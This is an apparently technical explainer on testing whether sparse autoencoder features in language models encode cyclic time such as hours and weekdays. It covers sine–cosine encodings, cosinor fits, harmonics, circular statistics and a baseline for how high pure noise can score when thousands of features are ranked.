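# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features encode cyclic time

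## Cyclic variables, sparse autoencoders and what it means to encode time

A cyclic variable is a quantity that returns to its starting value, as hours do when 00:00 follows 23:00, weekdays when Monday follows Sunday, and months when January follows December. Such variables are common in text, and a language model that can give the time four hours after 22:00 must handle the step from the end of the cycle back to its beginning. A natural guess is that the model stores hours or weekdays as positions on a circle. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks work, test this guess on the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks those numbers down into simpler pieces, and then look for pieces that vary with the hour, weekday or month.

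### The hour as a point on a circle

Encoding the hour as a number from 0 to 23 puts 23:00 and 00:00 at opposite ends of the scale, although they are only one hour apart. It also makes averages wrong. Midnight is halfway between 23:00 and 01:00, but the mean of 23 and 1 is 12, which is noon. Starting the count at a different hour moves the discontinuity but doesn't remove it.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, analysed the same fault in angles. An angle written as one number between 0 and 2π jumps from 2π back to 0 when it completes a circle, so neighbouring angles on either side of that point get numbers that are far apart. Zhou and colleagues argue that such codes can be harder for a network to fit. Choosing a different single number doesn't help, because a number that changes smoothly through the day and returns to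 its starting value must pass through the values in between at least twice, which gives two different times the same code.

The usual remedy is to encode the value as two numbers. Let t be the value and T the length of the cycle (24 for hours, 7 for weekdays, 12 for months). The formula θ = 2πt/T converts the value to an angle, called the phase, and the pair (cos θ, sin θ) represents it as a point on a circle of radius one. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) gives the example of 14:30, which is 52,200 seconds after midnight, or 0.6042 of the day. Its cosine is about −0.79 and its sine about −0.61. On this circle, adjacent whole hours are about 0.26 apart, including 23:00 and 00:00, and opposite hours are exactly 2 apart.

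*SoK* (2021), a survey of ways to encode the orientation of vehicles, points out that neither the sine nor the cosine alone converts back into a single angle. The cosine is −0.5 at both 08:00 and 16:00, and the sine is the same at 03:00 and 09:00. The two-argument arctangent (atan2 in most programming languages) converts the pair into a single angle anywhere on the circle, and *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) uses it to recover angles from a network's two outputs.

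A "one-hot" code is a sensible alternative to the circle. It represents each hour as a list of 24 numbers, with a 1 in that hour's position and 0 everywhere else. This keeps the hours distinct but discards their order, so 23:00 is as far from 00:00 as it is from noon. *Time-related feature engineering*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares several codes by using linear regression to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Plain numbers for hour, weekday and month gave an average error of about 14% of peak demand, sine and cosine pairs 12.5%, and one-hot codes 10%. This is probably partly because commuters hire bicycles in the morning and again in the evening, whereas a sine and cosine that complete one cycle a day can produce only one peak. The best code therefore depends on the task, and training won't necessarily lead a language model to represent hours on a circle.

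Unlike hours and weekdays, calendar years do not repeat. They are evenly spaced, so a single number can represent both their order and the distance between them. A date such as "March 2024" combines a cyclic month with a non-cyclic year. Weekdays are cyclic but, unlike hours, have nothing between one and the next in everyday use, so on a circle they are the seven corners of a heptagon.

### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

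A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. Most current language models are transformers, in which the activations most relevant to this subject form the residual stream. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a vector, one for each token, that holds whatever the model has computed about that token so far. Every layer updates the vector with the outputs of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each token separately. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

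Single neurons often have more than one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. The directions interfere slightly, but this does limited harm as long as only a few properties are present at a time.

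An SAE is an attempt to undo this mixing. It takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Df + c

The encoder first multiplies x by a matrix W, adds an offset b, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The result f is a list of feature activations, usually far longer than x and mostly zeros. The decoder then multiplies each activation by a fixed vector, the corresponding column of the matrix D, and adds up these products and an offset c to give x̂, an approximation of x. Each feature's column is its decoder direction. An SAE feature in this sense consists of an activation, which is never negative, and a decoder direction.

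Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize a loss with two terms. The first is the squared distance between x and x̂, and the second is a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which drives most of them to zero. TopK variants drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. The researcher chooses the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and the GPT-2 autoencoders in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for 768 dimensions, roughly 43 times as many.

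The autoencoder's training includes no labels for hours or weekdays, and its loss does not depend on what the language model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the decomposition into features is not unique.

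Cyclic variables add a further complication, because a circle needs a plane and a single feature can only add a non-negative amount of one direction, which moves the reconstruction along a ray. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside language models. It explains that two features spanning the plane could rebuild the circle only by being active together, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the autoencoder is likely to learn many features in that plane instead. Someone looking for a single weekday feature may therefore be looking for something that the training method discourages.

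### Four readings of "this feature encodes time"

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature that is more active in sentences about the morning than in sentences about the evening, and writes that it encodes time of day. This could mean that the activation varies with the phase, or that the phase can be read from this unit or a group of units, where a unit is any single number from the network or the autoencoder. A stronger reading is that time of day has its own unit, or compact group of units, in the autoencoder. An even stronger reading, which is about the model itself, is that the model uses the information.

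Philosophers and neuroscientists have long had the same trouble with the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information an internal state carries from that information's relevance to the system's goals, its format, and whether the system uses it. The paper treats none of these as the single correct meaning, since different research questions call for different ones. Its list doesn't cover the claim about the autoencoder, which concerns the researcher's instrument as much as the model.

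Variation with the phase is the easiest claim to support. Averaging the unit's activation over many texts for each hour and plotting the averages around the day gives the unit's tuning curve. The claim holds if the curve is not flat and stays that way on fresh texts. The curve can have any shape. A unit that is active only at 07:00 varies with the phase, as does one whose activation rises and falls over the whole day. But other things also vary with the hour, so a feature for the word "breakfast" will peak in the morning in ordinary text even though it has nothing to do with clocks. Baker and colleagues make the same point about cells in the visual cortex, which, if correlation is enough, represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture all at once. Using sentences that differ only in the stated time removes some of this ambiguity.

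A unit can pass that test perfectly and still not reveal the hour. If its activation follows cos θ exactly (plus a constant, to keep it above zero), it has the same value at 08:00 and at 16:00. To show that the phase is readable, researchers train a decoder, usually a linear one, to predict cos θ and sin θ from a weighted sum of units, then measure its error on unseen data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why the choice of test data matters. If researchers train a decoder to separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, then test it on new recordings of brain responses to the same photographs, its success shows only that the photographs produce different responses. To show that the responses distinguish cats from dogs in general, they need to test it on photographs of new cats and dogs. By the same reasoning, researchers should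 test a decoder for the hour on sentences, and preferably ways of writing the time, that were absent from its training data.

Whether a variable can be read from a representation depends on the decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks for drone recognition, defines encoding without reference to a decoder. A representation encodes a variable if the two share more than a set amount of mutual information, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The variable is decodable if some decoder in a given family can recover it within a tolerated error. An activation can therefore carry some information about the hour even when every decoder in the family exceeds that error. Linear decoders are popular because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas note, success with one indicates that a single downstream neuron could read out the same information.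 However, a linear decoder can give a large weight to a unit that contains only noise, because that unit cancels noise in another, so a large weight on a feature does not show that the feature itself follows the clock.

An encoding model predicts activations from the variable, and a decoding model predicts the variable from activations. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that neither is related to the "encoder" and "decoder" of machine learning, which in an SAE are the two halves of the network.

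The claim that an SAE gives time its own features needs evidence about the dictionary, because the phase may be easy to read from the residual stream even if the SAE spreads it over hundreds of features that also respond to other things. To support the claim, a researcher has to name a small, fixed set of features, show that they are active when a text mentions the variable and quiet otherwise, and show that their combined contributions put the values in the right order around a loop. For its analysis of months, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) selected units, either single SAE features or whole groups, that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of at least one month's name in the Pile, a large collection of text, and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. A feature that responds only to "March" can pass this test, so the circle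 has to be shown separately. Repeating the search with a second autoencoder also makes sense because, as Hu and colleagues report, individual features can change from one training run to the next while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same.

None of this establishes that the model uses the information. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states formally that a decoder can recover a variable from a representation even when changing that variable does not change the system's output. Evidence of use has to come from intervention. One method is removal. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* subtracts the contributions of chosen features (each activation times its decoder direction) from the residual stream and leaves everything else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Another method is steering, in which the researcher changes the activation during a run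 and observes how the answer changes.

A drop in accuracy after removal is weak evidence by itself, since many kinds of damage lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does, and they ask for predictions specific enough to tell rival accounts apart. Cyclic variables are well suited to such predictions. If the model reads the hour from an angle, turning that angle by a quarter of the circle should shift its answers by six hours, across midnight as well as at noon, without changing its answers about other subjects. A null result can also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that after researchers disable an attention head, later parts of a network can partly compensate, so a model's behavior may barely change when it loses a component that it normally uses.

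## Fitting a sine and a cosine to one unit

A tuning curve shows whether a unit's activation varies with the phase, but an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers need a score. They usually fit a single smooth wave to the unit's activation and measure how much of the variation the wave explains. This score is quick to compute but easy to misread. For example, a unit whose activation rises in a straight line from Monday to Sunday scores twice as high as a unit that is always active on one day and never on the others.

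### The encoding regression

Let z be a unit's activation on a text and θ the phase of the time that the text mentions. The encoding regression predicts the activation from the phase:

z = a + b cos θ + c sin θ + error

Least squares chooses a, b and c so that the squared differences between actual and predicted activations have the smallest possible sum. The formula contains two waves, but they add up to one:

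b cos θ + c sin θ = A cos(θ − φ),  with A = √(b² + c²) and φ = atan2(c, b)

The amplitude A is the height of the wave's peak above its midline a, and the preferred phase φ is where the wave peaks. If a fit to the hours gives b = −0.5 and c = 0.87, the amplitude is 1 and the preferred phase is 120°, a third of the way through the day, or 08:00. Without the sine term, the wave could peak only at midnight or noon.

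The periodic fit is the R² of this regression, which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of z from its mean. It ranges from 0 to 1. Doubling every activation or adding a constant to all of them does not change it, so it can be used to compare units whose activations differ greatly in size.

The arithmetic is simple when every value of the variable occurs equally often, for instance when a researcher writes the same number of sentences for each weekday. The cosine and sine are then uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/2, which gives

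a = mean of z,  b = 2 × mean of (z cos θ),  c = 2 × mean of (z sin θ)

R² = (b² + c²) / (2 × variance of z)

Biologists call this regression the cosinor. *Cosinor-based rhythmometry* (Cornelissen, 2014) traces it to studies of daily rhythms, where the data were often short and patchy. Least squares could be used on such data, whereas the spectral methods of the time needed evenly spaced measurements over more than one cycle. In a typical application, researchers fitted a 24-hour cosine to six values four hours apart, where each value was the number of animals that survived an intervention at that time of day. Biologists call a the MESOR (midline estimating statistic of rhythm), the preferred phase the acrophase, and the periodic fit the "percentage rhythm".

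The cosinor assumes that the period is known in advance, and Cornelissen warns that results for an arbitrary trial period can't be taken at face value. For weekdays, the calendar fixes the period at seven. The standard F test for significance compares the variance the wave explains with the variance left over. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance at every phase. Melatonin violates the equal-variance assumption because its level is always low by day and varies widely at night. Many SAE features probably violate it in the same way, since they are zero on most texts and variable on the few where they are active. R² still describes the fit then, but the p-value from the F test may be wrong.

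Neuroscientists use the same equation to describe neurons in the motor cortex, whose firing depends on the direction of a movement. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* fits it to each recording channel, with the angle from a cursor to its target as θ. Real neurons follow the cosine only roughly. A cosine falls halfway to its minimum at 90° from its peak, but according to *Neural Coding of Movement Direction in the Healthy Human Brain*, most neurons recorded in monkeys over 20 directions of movement had narrower curves, with half-widths most often around 50°. A smooth bump of that width still has a periodic fit of about 0.84, so a unit can score high even if its curve is visibly different from a cosine.

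### The decoding regression

Decoding runs in the other direction. For a single unit it consists of two regressions, one for each coordinate of the point on the circle:

cos θ = p + q z + error,  sin θ = r + s z + error

With many units, each equation gets one weight per unit. Researchers commonly average the R² of the two equations.

For one unit and evenly sampled phases, the average of the R² values for the cosine and sine is exactly half the encoding R². Each regression has one predictor, so its R² is a squared correlation. The squared correlation of z is b²/(2 × variance of z) with cos θ and c²/(2 × variance of z) with sin θ. These add up to the encoding R², so their average can't exceed 0.5. A unit that follows cos θ perfectly reaches this limit, with an R² of 1 for the cosine and 0 for the sine.

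As z changes, the predicted point (p + qz, r + sz) moves along a straight line, so it can't follow a circle. The best-fitting line lies along a diameter and captures half of the variance. A decoding score of 0.45 is therefore close to the best possible for a single unit, though it would be mediocre for a group of fifty.

The limit depends on which days the test sentences mention and on the decoder being linear. If the sentences mention only Monday and Thursday, a straight line passes through both points, and any unit that separates the two days can score 1. A nonlinear decoder can also exceed the limit. If a unit has a different value on each of the seven days, a lookup table could convert those values into angles.

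Decoding also has trouble with ambiguous evidence, however many units it uses. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025) tried predicting the clock time of photographs as a sine–cosine pair and found a clear gap between the distributions of the predicted and true points. It concluded that regression handles the ambiguity between time and appearance poorly. Suppose, for example, that the light in a photograph fits 08:00 and 16:00 equally well. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint between those two points on the circle, which lies at half the radius in the direction of noon. Converted to an angle, it gives 12:00, which is neither of the likely times. The short radius is a sign of the ambiguity, but atan2 discards it.

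### Idealised units on seven weekdays

Take a unit with activation 1 on Mondays and 0 on all other days, and give Monday the phase 0. The mean activation is 1/7 and the variance is 1/7 − 1/49 = 6/49. The coefficients are b = 2/7 and c = 0, so the wave explains a variance of (2/7)²/2 = 2/49, and the periodic fit is (2/49)/(6/49) = 1/3. Choosing a different day gives the same result. A unit that detects Mondays perfectly therefore gets the expected score of seven random day averages.

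For a cycle with n values, the same calculation gives a score of 2/(n − 1), so a unit for a single month scores 0.18 and a unit for a single hour scores 0.09. Both are as reliable as the Monday unit and score lower only because a sine and a cosine fit a single spike less well when the cycle has more values.

A weekend detector, active on Saturday and Sunday, scores much higher. Its variance is 2/7 − 4/49 = 10/49. The two active days are neighbours on the circle, so their contributions mostly add, giving an amplitude of (4/7) cos(π/7), or about 0.515. Half of its square is 0.133, and dividing by 10/49 gives 0.65. A unit active from Monday to Friday has the same score because it is active exactly when the weekend detector is not.

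A unit that rises in equal steps from 0 on Monday to 6 on Sunday is not cyclic, because its largest jump is between Sunday and the next Monday, where a cyclic code should be continuous. Its variance is 4, its amplitude is 1/sin(π/7), or about 2.30, and its periodic fit is 2.66/4 = 0.66, a little above the weekend detector's. The equivalent ramps over 12 months and 24 hours score 0.63 and 0.61. The score doesn't show the jump, but the errors of the fit do. The fitted wave is 4 on Sunday and 2 on Monday, while the true values are 6 and 0. Cornelissen recommends plotting these errors after every fit.

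SAE activations are never negative, so a natural shape for a feature is a cosine with its lower half cut off, max(0, cos θ). Over a continuous cycle, this rectified cosine has a mean of 1/π and a mean square of 1/4, so its variance is 1/4 − 1/π² = 0.149. Its first harmonic has an amplitude of 1/2 and a variance of 1/8, which gives a periodic fit of 0.125/0.149, or about 0.84. A unit that is on for the twelve hours from 06:00 through 17:00 and off for the other twelve scores almost the same, 0.82, although its activation only distinguishes one half of the day from the other. The score falls as the block of active hours shrinks, to 0.54 for six hours and 0.27 for three.

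These figures are for units without noise. When activations vary between texts about the same day, R² depends on whether the fit uses the individual texts or the seven daily averages. With equal numbers of texts per day, the R² for individual texts equals the R² for the averages multiplied by the share of the total variance that lies between days. If the Monday unit is active on only half of the texts about Monday, the R² for the averages is still 1/3, but the R² for the individual texts is 2/13, or about 0.15.

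A low score on individual texts can come from noise or from a tuning curve of the wrong shape. Cornelissen describes a test that separates the two by splitting the squared errors into "pure error", the scatter of repeated measurements around their own average, and "lack of fit", the distance of those averages from the fitted wave. The Monday unit that misses half its texts has both kinds of error.

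Low-scoring units can still carry the day between them. Give each weekday its own one-day unit, z₁ to z₇. Then

cos θ = cos θ₁ · z₁ + … + cos θ₇ · z₇

holds exactly, where θ₁ to θ₇ are the phases of the seven days, and the same formula works for the sine. On any day only one unit is active, and its weight is the right answer. The decoding R² of the group is 1, although each member alone scores only 1/6. Twenty-four one-hour units would also give the hour exactly, and every one of them would have a periodic fit of only 0.09. A researcher who discarded all units below 0.5 would discard the entire code.

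*Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* compares a simulated network with data from motor cortex. In both, the R² of the cosine fit varies a lot between neurons, and those with a low R² have irregular tuning curves, some with two peaks. Even so, a weighted sum of the simulated neurons' activity reproduces muscle activity very accurately. The paper also cites earlier arguments that the non-cosine part of the tuning is essential for such a readout.

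High scores can be just as misleading. A unit that only detects weekends, or whose activation rises in a straight line, could have a periodic fit of 0.65, and one that only switches between day and night could reach 0.8. A perfect score of 1 shows only that the unit follows one wave. Representing the full circle requires at least one more unit with a different preferred phase.

### Adding higher harmonics

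Some units fail the test because they peak more than once per cycle. Consider a unit for "eight o'clock" that is active at both 08:00 and 20:00. The two hours are opposite each other on the circle, so their contributions cancel and the periodic fit is exactly 0, although the unit is perfectly regular. The remedy is to add faster waves:

z = a + b₁ cos θ + c₁ sin θ + b₂ cos 2θ + c₂ sin 2θ + …

The second harmonic completes two cycles per period, so 08:00 and 20:00 have the same phase and their contributions add. This harmonic explains 0.18 of the variance of the eight o'clock unit, and the remaining even harmonics explain the rest.

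Biologists add harmonics for the same reason. Cornelissen shows a week of blood pressure readings that a 24-hour cosine fits badly. Adding a 12-hour component makes the errors meet the assumptions of the test. In general, this two-wave model can follow the drop at night, the sharper rise after waking and the dip after meals.

With evenly sampled phases, the harmonics don't overlap, so each has its own share of the variance. Each of the first three harmonics has 1/3 of the variance for the Monday unit. The shares are 0.65, 0.31 and 0.04 for the weekend detector, and 0.66, 0.20 and 0.13 for the ramp. Using all three shares separates the weekend detector from the ramp only slightly better than using the first harmonic's share alone.

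In all three cases the shares add up to 1, as they would for any other unit. A model with p harmonics has 2p + 1 coefficients, so a model with three has seven, the same as the number of days in a week. It can therefore fit any seven daily averages perfectly, including random ones. Shuffling the calendar so that Thursday followed Monday would usually change the first harmonic's share, but the total would still be 1. With three harmonics, the regression is equivalent to a one-hot code with a free value for every day, so a perfect fit to the averages is no evidence of a cycle.

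Longer cycles can be fitted with more harmonics. Two harmonics over 24 hours use five coefficients for 24 averages, so a good fit is still informative. However, two harmonics fit sharply tuned units poorly. For a unit active in only one hour, each of the first eleven harmonics explains only 2/23 of the variance, so explaining half takes six harmonics and 13 coefficients.

The same trade-off appears when the sine and cosine are inputs to a forecasting model. One-hot codes gave better forecasts of bicycle rentals but need many more inputs. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a code of five numbers, with a sine–cosine pair for the hour, another for the weekday, and one marker for holidays. One-hot codes need 24 numbers for the hour and seven for the weekday, or 32 with the holiday marker.

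For weekdays, reporting the first harmonic separately is therefore more informative than reporting the total. The first harmonic measures how much the unit's activation rises and falls in one cycle per week, and the remainder measures all other variation between days.

### Other scores for a single unit

The circular-linear correlation is equivalent to the periodic fit, because its square equals the R² of the encoding regression. Berens (2009), in *CircStat*, a toolbox for statistics on angles, computes it from a variable's correlations with the cosine and the sine, and the correlation between the cosine and the sine. Usage of the name varies between papers. *Movement Dependence and Layer Specificity of Entorhinal Phase Precession in Two-Dimensional Environments* uses "linear-circular" when the angle is the predictor and reserves "circular-linear" for a different calculation in which the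 angle is the outcome.

The mean vector length is highest for a different shape of response. Researchers use it for head-direction cells, neurons that fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction. For each direction, they draw an arrow pointing that way, with a length equal to the firing rate there. They then add the arrows and divide the length of the result by the sum of the rates. When phases are evenly sampled, the mean vector length equals A/(2a), where A is the amplitude and a is the mean in the encoding regression. It makes sense only for activations that are never negative, which is true of SAE features.

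Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) point out in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* that this score reaches 1 only if a cell responds to a single angle, so it mixes how selective the cell is with how narrow its curve is. For days of the week, the score almost reverses the ranking by periodic fit. The Monday unit scores 1, while the wave 1 + cos θ scores only 0.5. The score also changes with the baseline. The weekend detector scores 0.90 and its complement, the Monday-to-Friday unit, scores 0.36, although their periodic fits are identical.

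There is no standard threshold for the length. *Environment Symmetry Drives a Multidirectional Code in Rat Retrosplenial Cortex* required a length above 0.26 and a minimum firing rate for an ordinary head-direction cell. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* used 0.3 for cells tuned to an internal sense of direction. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* set its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from shuffled recordings. The weekday ramp from 0 to 6 has a length of 0.38, which would exceed both fixed thresholds. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 lowers the length to 0.29, which would exceed only the 0.26 threshold.

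Scores based on the peak alone are worse. One such index takes a neuron's response at its best angle, subtracts the response at right angles to it, and divides the difference by the best response. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no preference and obtained 0.58 on this index, because the angle with the largest response counts as "preferred" even when noise alone made it the largest. Ranking SAE features by the gap between their highest and lowest daily activations could likewise give a high rank to features with no preferred day.

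The Rayleigh test converts the mean vector length into a p-value, the probability that random directions would produce a vector at least as long. It detects tuning but poorly measures its strength. Berens applies it to three neurons from a monkey's visual cortex whose vector lengths are about 0.26, 0.73 and 0.81, and all three give p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The test also needs a count of independent observations. Neurons have spikes that can be counted, but the scale of an SAE activation is arbitrary. If activations were treated as counts, multiplying them by ten would make any feature more "significant". Comparing the score with scores from shuffled data avoids this problem.

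Like the first harmonic, the Rayleigh test cannot detect two equal and opposite peaks, because the arrows cancel. Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2019), in *The Hermans–Rasson test as a powerful alternative to the Rayleigh test*, confirmed this in simulations with 10,000 samples per setting. The Hermans–Rasson test detected such patterns well and was only slightly weaker than the Rayleigh test when there was a single peak. Three or four evenly spaced peaks were hard to detect with every test they tried, even with 60 observations.

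Multiplying the angle is an older solution. Doubling it makes opposite peaks coincide, which amounts to testing the second harmonic. The study of rat retrosplenial cortex used doubled angles to find cells with two preferred directions and quadrupled angles for cells with four. According to *Circular data in biology*, the method works only if the researcher knows the number of peaks, the peaks are evenly spaced, and each is symmetrical. The paper suggests that real data may seldom meet all these conditions.

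A more flexible option is to fit a bump of adjustable width. The von Mises curve, the circular counterpart of the bell curve, has the form

z = a₁ + a₂ exp(a₃ cos(θ − a₄))

where a₄ is the preferred phase and a₃ sets the width. *Attention amplifies neural representations of changes in sensory input* fits it to neurons' responses to 12 directions of motion, along with a skewed version that has a fifth parameter. With a small a₃ the curve is almost a cosine, and with a large one it is a spike, so both the wave 1 + cos θ and the Monday unit can get nearly perfect scores. It can't reproduce the ramp's sudden drop, nor can it rise equally on three neighbouring days and stay flat elsewhere. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* adds a parameter that flattens the top of the curve, which would help with the latter. On weekdays, however, four or five parameters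 for seven averages leave little to test. The fit also requires a numerical search for each unit, whereas the encoding regression has an exact formula.

Information measures drop the assumption of a shape altogether. A common index for neurons is

I = Σ pᵢ (λᵢ/λ) log₂(λᵢ/λ)

where pᵢ is the share of time spent at value i, λᵢ the firing rate there and λ the average rate. *Functional properties of stellate cells in medial entorhinal cortex layer II* reports it alongside the mean vector length. With activation in place of firing rate, the Monday unit gets log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, the most possible for seven days. The index rewards concentration on a few values and pays no attention to their order, so a wave with two cycles per week scores the same as a wave with one.

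| Unit on seven weekdays | Periodic fit | Decoding R² (average) | Mean vector length | Information index (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle per week, 1 + cos θ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Two cycles per week, 1 + cos 2θ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Monday only | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| Weekend | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Ramp from 0 to 6 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

This index differs from the full mutual information between the day and the activation. Without noise, the ramp has the maximum mutual information, 2.81 bits, because each day has its own value. The Monday unit has only 0.59 bits because its activation doesn't distinguish between the other six days. Both quantities are hard to estimate from limited data. *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code* notes that the index falls as the bins get larger, and corrects for this by estimating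 each tuning curve on 90% of the data and evaluating it on the rest.

Fourier power, another common measure, is closely related to the encoding regression. Cornelissen notes that fitting a cosine at each frequency gives the same result as a discrete Fourier transform when the data are evenly spaced. The power at the first harmonic is proportional to b² + c², the numerator of the periodic fit. Fourier power isn't divided by the fit's denominator, so it grows with the size of the activations and doesn't account for other variation around the wave.

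Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* how much this omission can matter. They looked at how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999, searching for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Every system they examined had peaks in Fourier power at these periods, and so did a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained linear classifiers to read a number's last digit from its embedding, the vector a model stores for that token. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifiers scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings but stayed at chance on those of an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10.

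Fu and colleagues prove that power at a period or its harmonics is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to succeed. Their construction uses a single unit whose activation for the number r + 10m is Ar + Bm, where r is the last digit. The constant A alone determines the power at period 10 and its harmonics. When B is small, numbers that share a last digit have similar activations, so the digits are easy to tell apart. As B grows, activations for different digits interleave and a linear classifier's accuracy falls towards chance, while the peak in the spectrum stays the same. The periodic fit would also get worse, provided the researcher computed it on the individual numbers and not on the ten averages.

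## Ranking thousands of units by periodic fit

To find SAE features for a cyclic variable, researchers usually compute the periodic fit of every feature and look at the highest scores. When the fit is computed on seven weekday averages, the best of 16,384 pure-noise units scores about 0.99. A fit that would be impressive for a unit chosen in advance may therefore be due to chance if the unit was chosen for its high score.

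### From prompts to a ranked list

Ranking SAE features by how well they follow a label is common practice. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) trains autoencoders on embeddings of reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer. It correlates each feature with whether the final answer was right and keeps the 20 features with the largest correlations. GPT-4o then describes each feature from ten passages that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it. For a cyclic variable, the periodic fit replaces the correlation, and the other steps stay much the same.

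The researcher starts by writing prompts with known times. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) combines 20 templates, such as "On {day}, she missed her train", with all seven days to make 140 prompts. Every template occurs with every day, so the rest of the sentence can't vary with the day. In observational data, other things can vary with time. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026) trains an autoencoder on hourly summaries of people's encrypted network traffic and orders 12 of its features by their hour of peak activity, from night to evening. These features probably follow what people do at different hours.

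The next choice is which token to read. A unit read at the weekday token may be responding only to the word. Reading a later token, such as the final full stop, limits the search to information that the model has carried forward.

Averaging the 20 activations for each day removes differences between templates, so a unit whose activation varies slightly but consistently with the day can score close to 1. But the averages don't show how rarely a unit is active. If a unit is active on only three of the 140 prompts, and these happen to mention three consecutive days, its periodic fit is 0.84 on the daily averages but 0.02 on the individual prompts.

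Units that are almost always zero need separate treatment. A unit that is zero on every prompt has no variance, so its R² is 0/0. Scikit-learn's r2_score function returns 1 by default when a prediction matches constant data exactly, which would rank every silent unit first. The usual remedy is to require a minimum level of activity. *Meta-analysis of Diurnal Transcriptomics in Mouse Liver* drops genes with fewer than two reads on average before testing the rest for a 24-hour rhythm. This leaves 16,214 genes in an average study, about as many as there are features in a small SAE. *From Packets to Patterns* found 337 active features among 512 and kept the 70 that also passed a test of generality across users. A high minimum can remove a feature that is active only at 07:00, even if it is reliably active then.

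Removing outliers is more dangerous. *Circadian Modulation of Semantic Exploration in Social Media Language* (2026) discards values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of its data before fitting a cosinor. This is reasonable for its measure of how varied the posts' language is. But if an SAE feature is active on fewer than a quarter of the prompts, both quartiles are zero, and the same rule removes every prompt that activates the feature.

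Finally, the researcher fits the encoding regression to each remaining unit, sorts the units by R², and inspects the tuning curves of the top few dozen and the texts that activate them most strongly.

### The best score that noise can produce

Suppose that a unit's n averages are independent draws from one normal distribution. Subtracting their mean leaves n − 1 independent directions of variation. The cosine and sine take up two of these, and the errors of the fit take up the other n − 3. Let X be the sum of squares along the first two directions and Y the sum along the rest, both divided by the noise variance. Then

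R² = X/(X + Y)

which exceeds r whenever X exceeds Yr/(1 − r). X is a sum of two squared standard normal variables, so it exceeds any value x with probability e^(−x/2). Putting Yr/(1 − r) in place of x and averaging over Y, which has a chi-square distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom, gives

P(R² > r) = (1 − r)^((n−3)/2)

This is the upper tail of the distribution Beta(1, (n − 3)/2), whose mean is 2/(n − 1). For seven weekdays the exponent is 2, so one noise unit in a hundred has a score above 0.9. Multiplying this probability by 16,384 gives the expected number of noise units above any score. The table gives the score at which this expected number is one and, if the units are independent, the distribution of the best score.

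| Number of averages | Mean score of a noise unit | Score that one unit in 16,384 exceeds | Median of the best score | 95th percentile of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (weekdays) | 0.33 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 12 (months) | 0.18 | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.940 |
| 24 (hours) | 0.09 | 0.603 | 0.617 | 0.701 |

Even if every unit were pure noise, many would score high in a weekday ranking. About 160 would exceed 0.9, and about 2,000 would score higher than a perfect weekend detector. The number of phases matters more than the size of the dictionary. With eight times as many units (131,072), the hourly figure in the third column rises only from 0.60 to 0.67.

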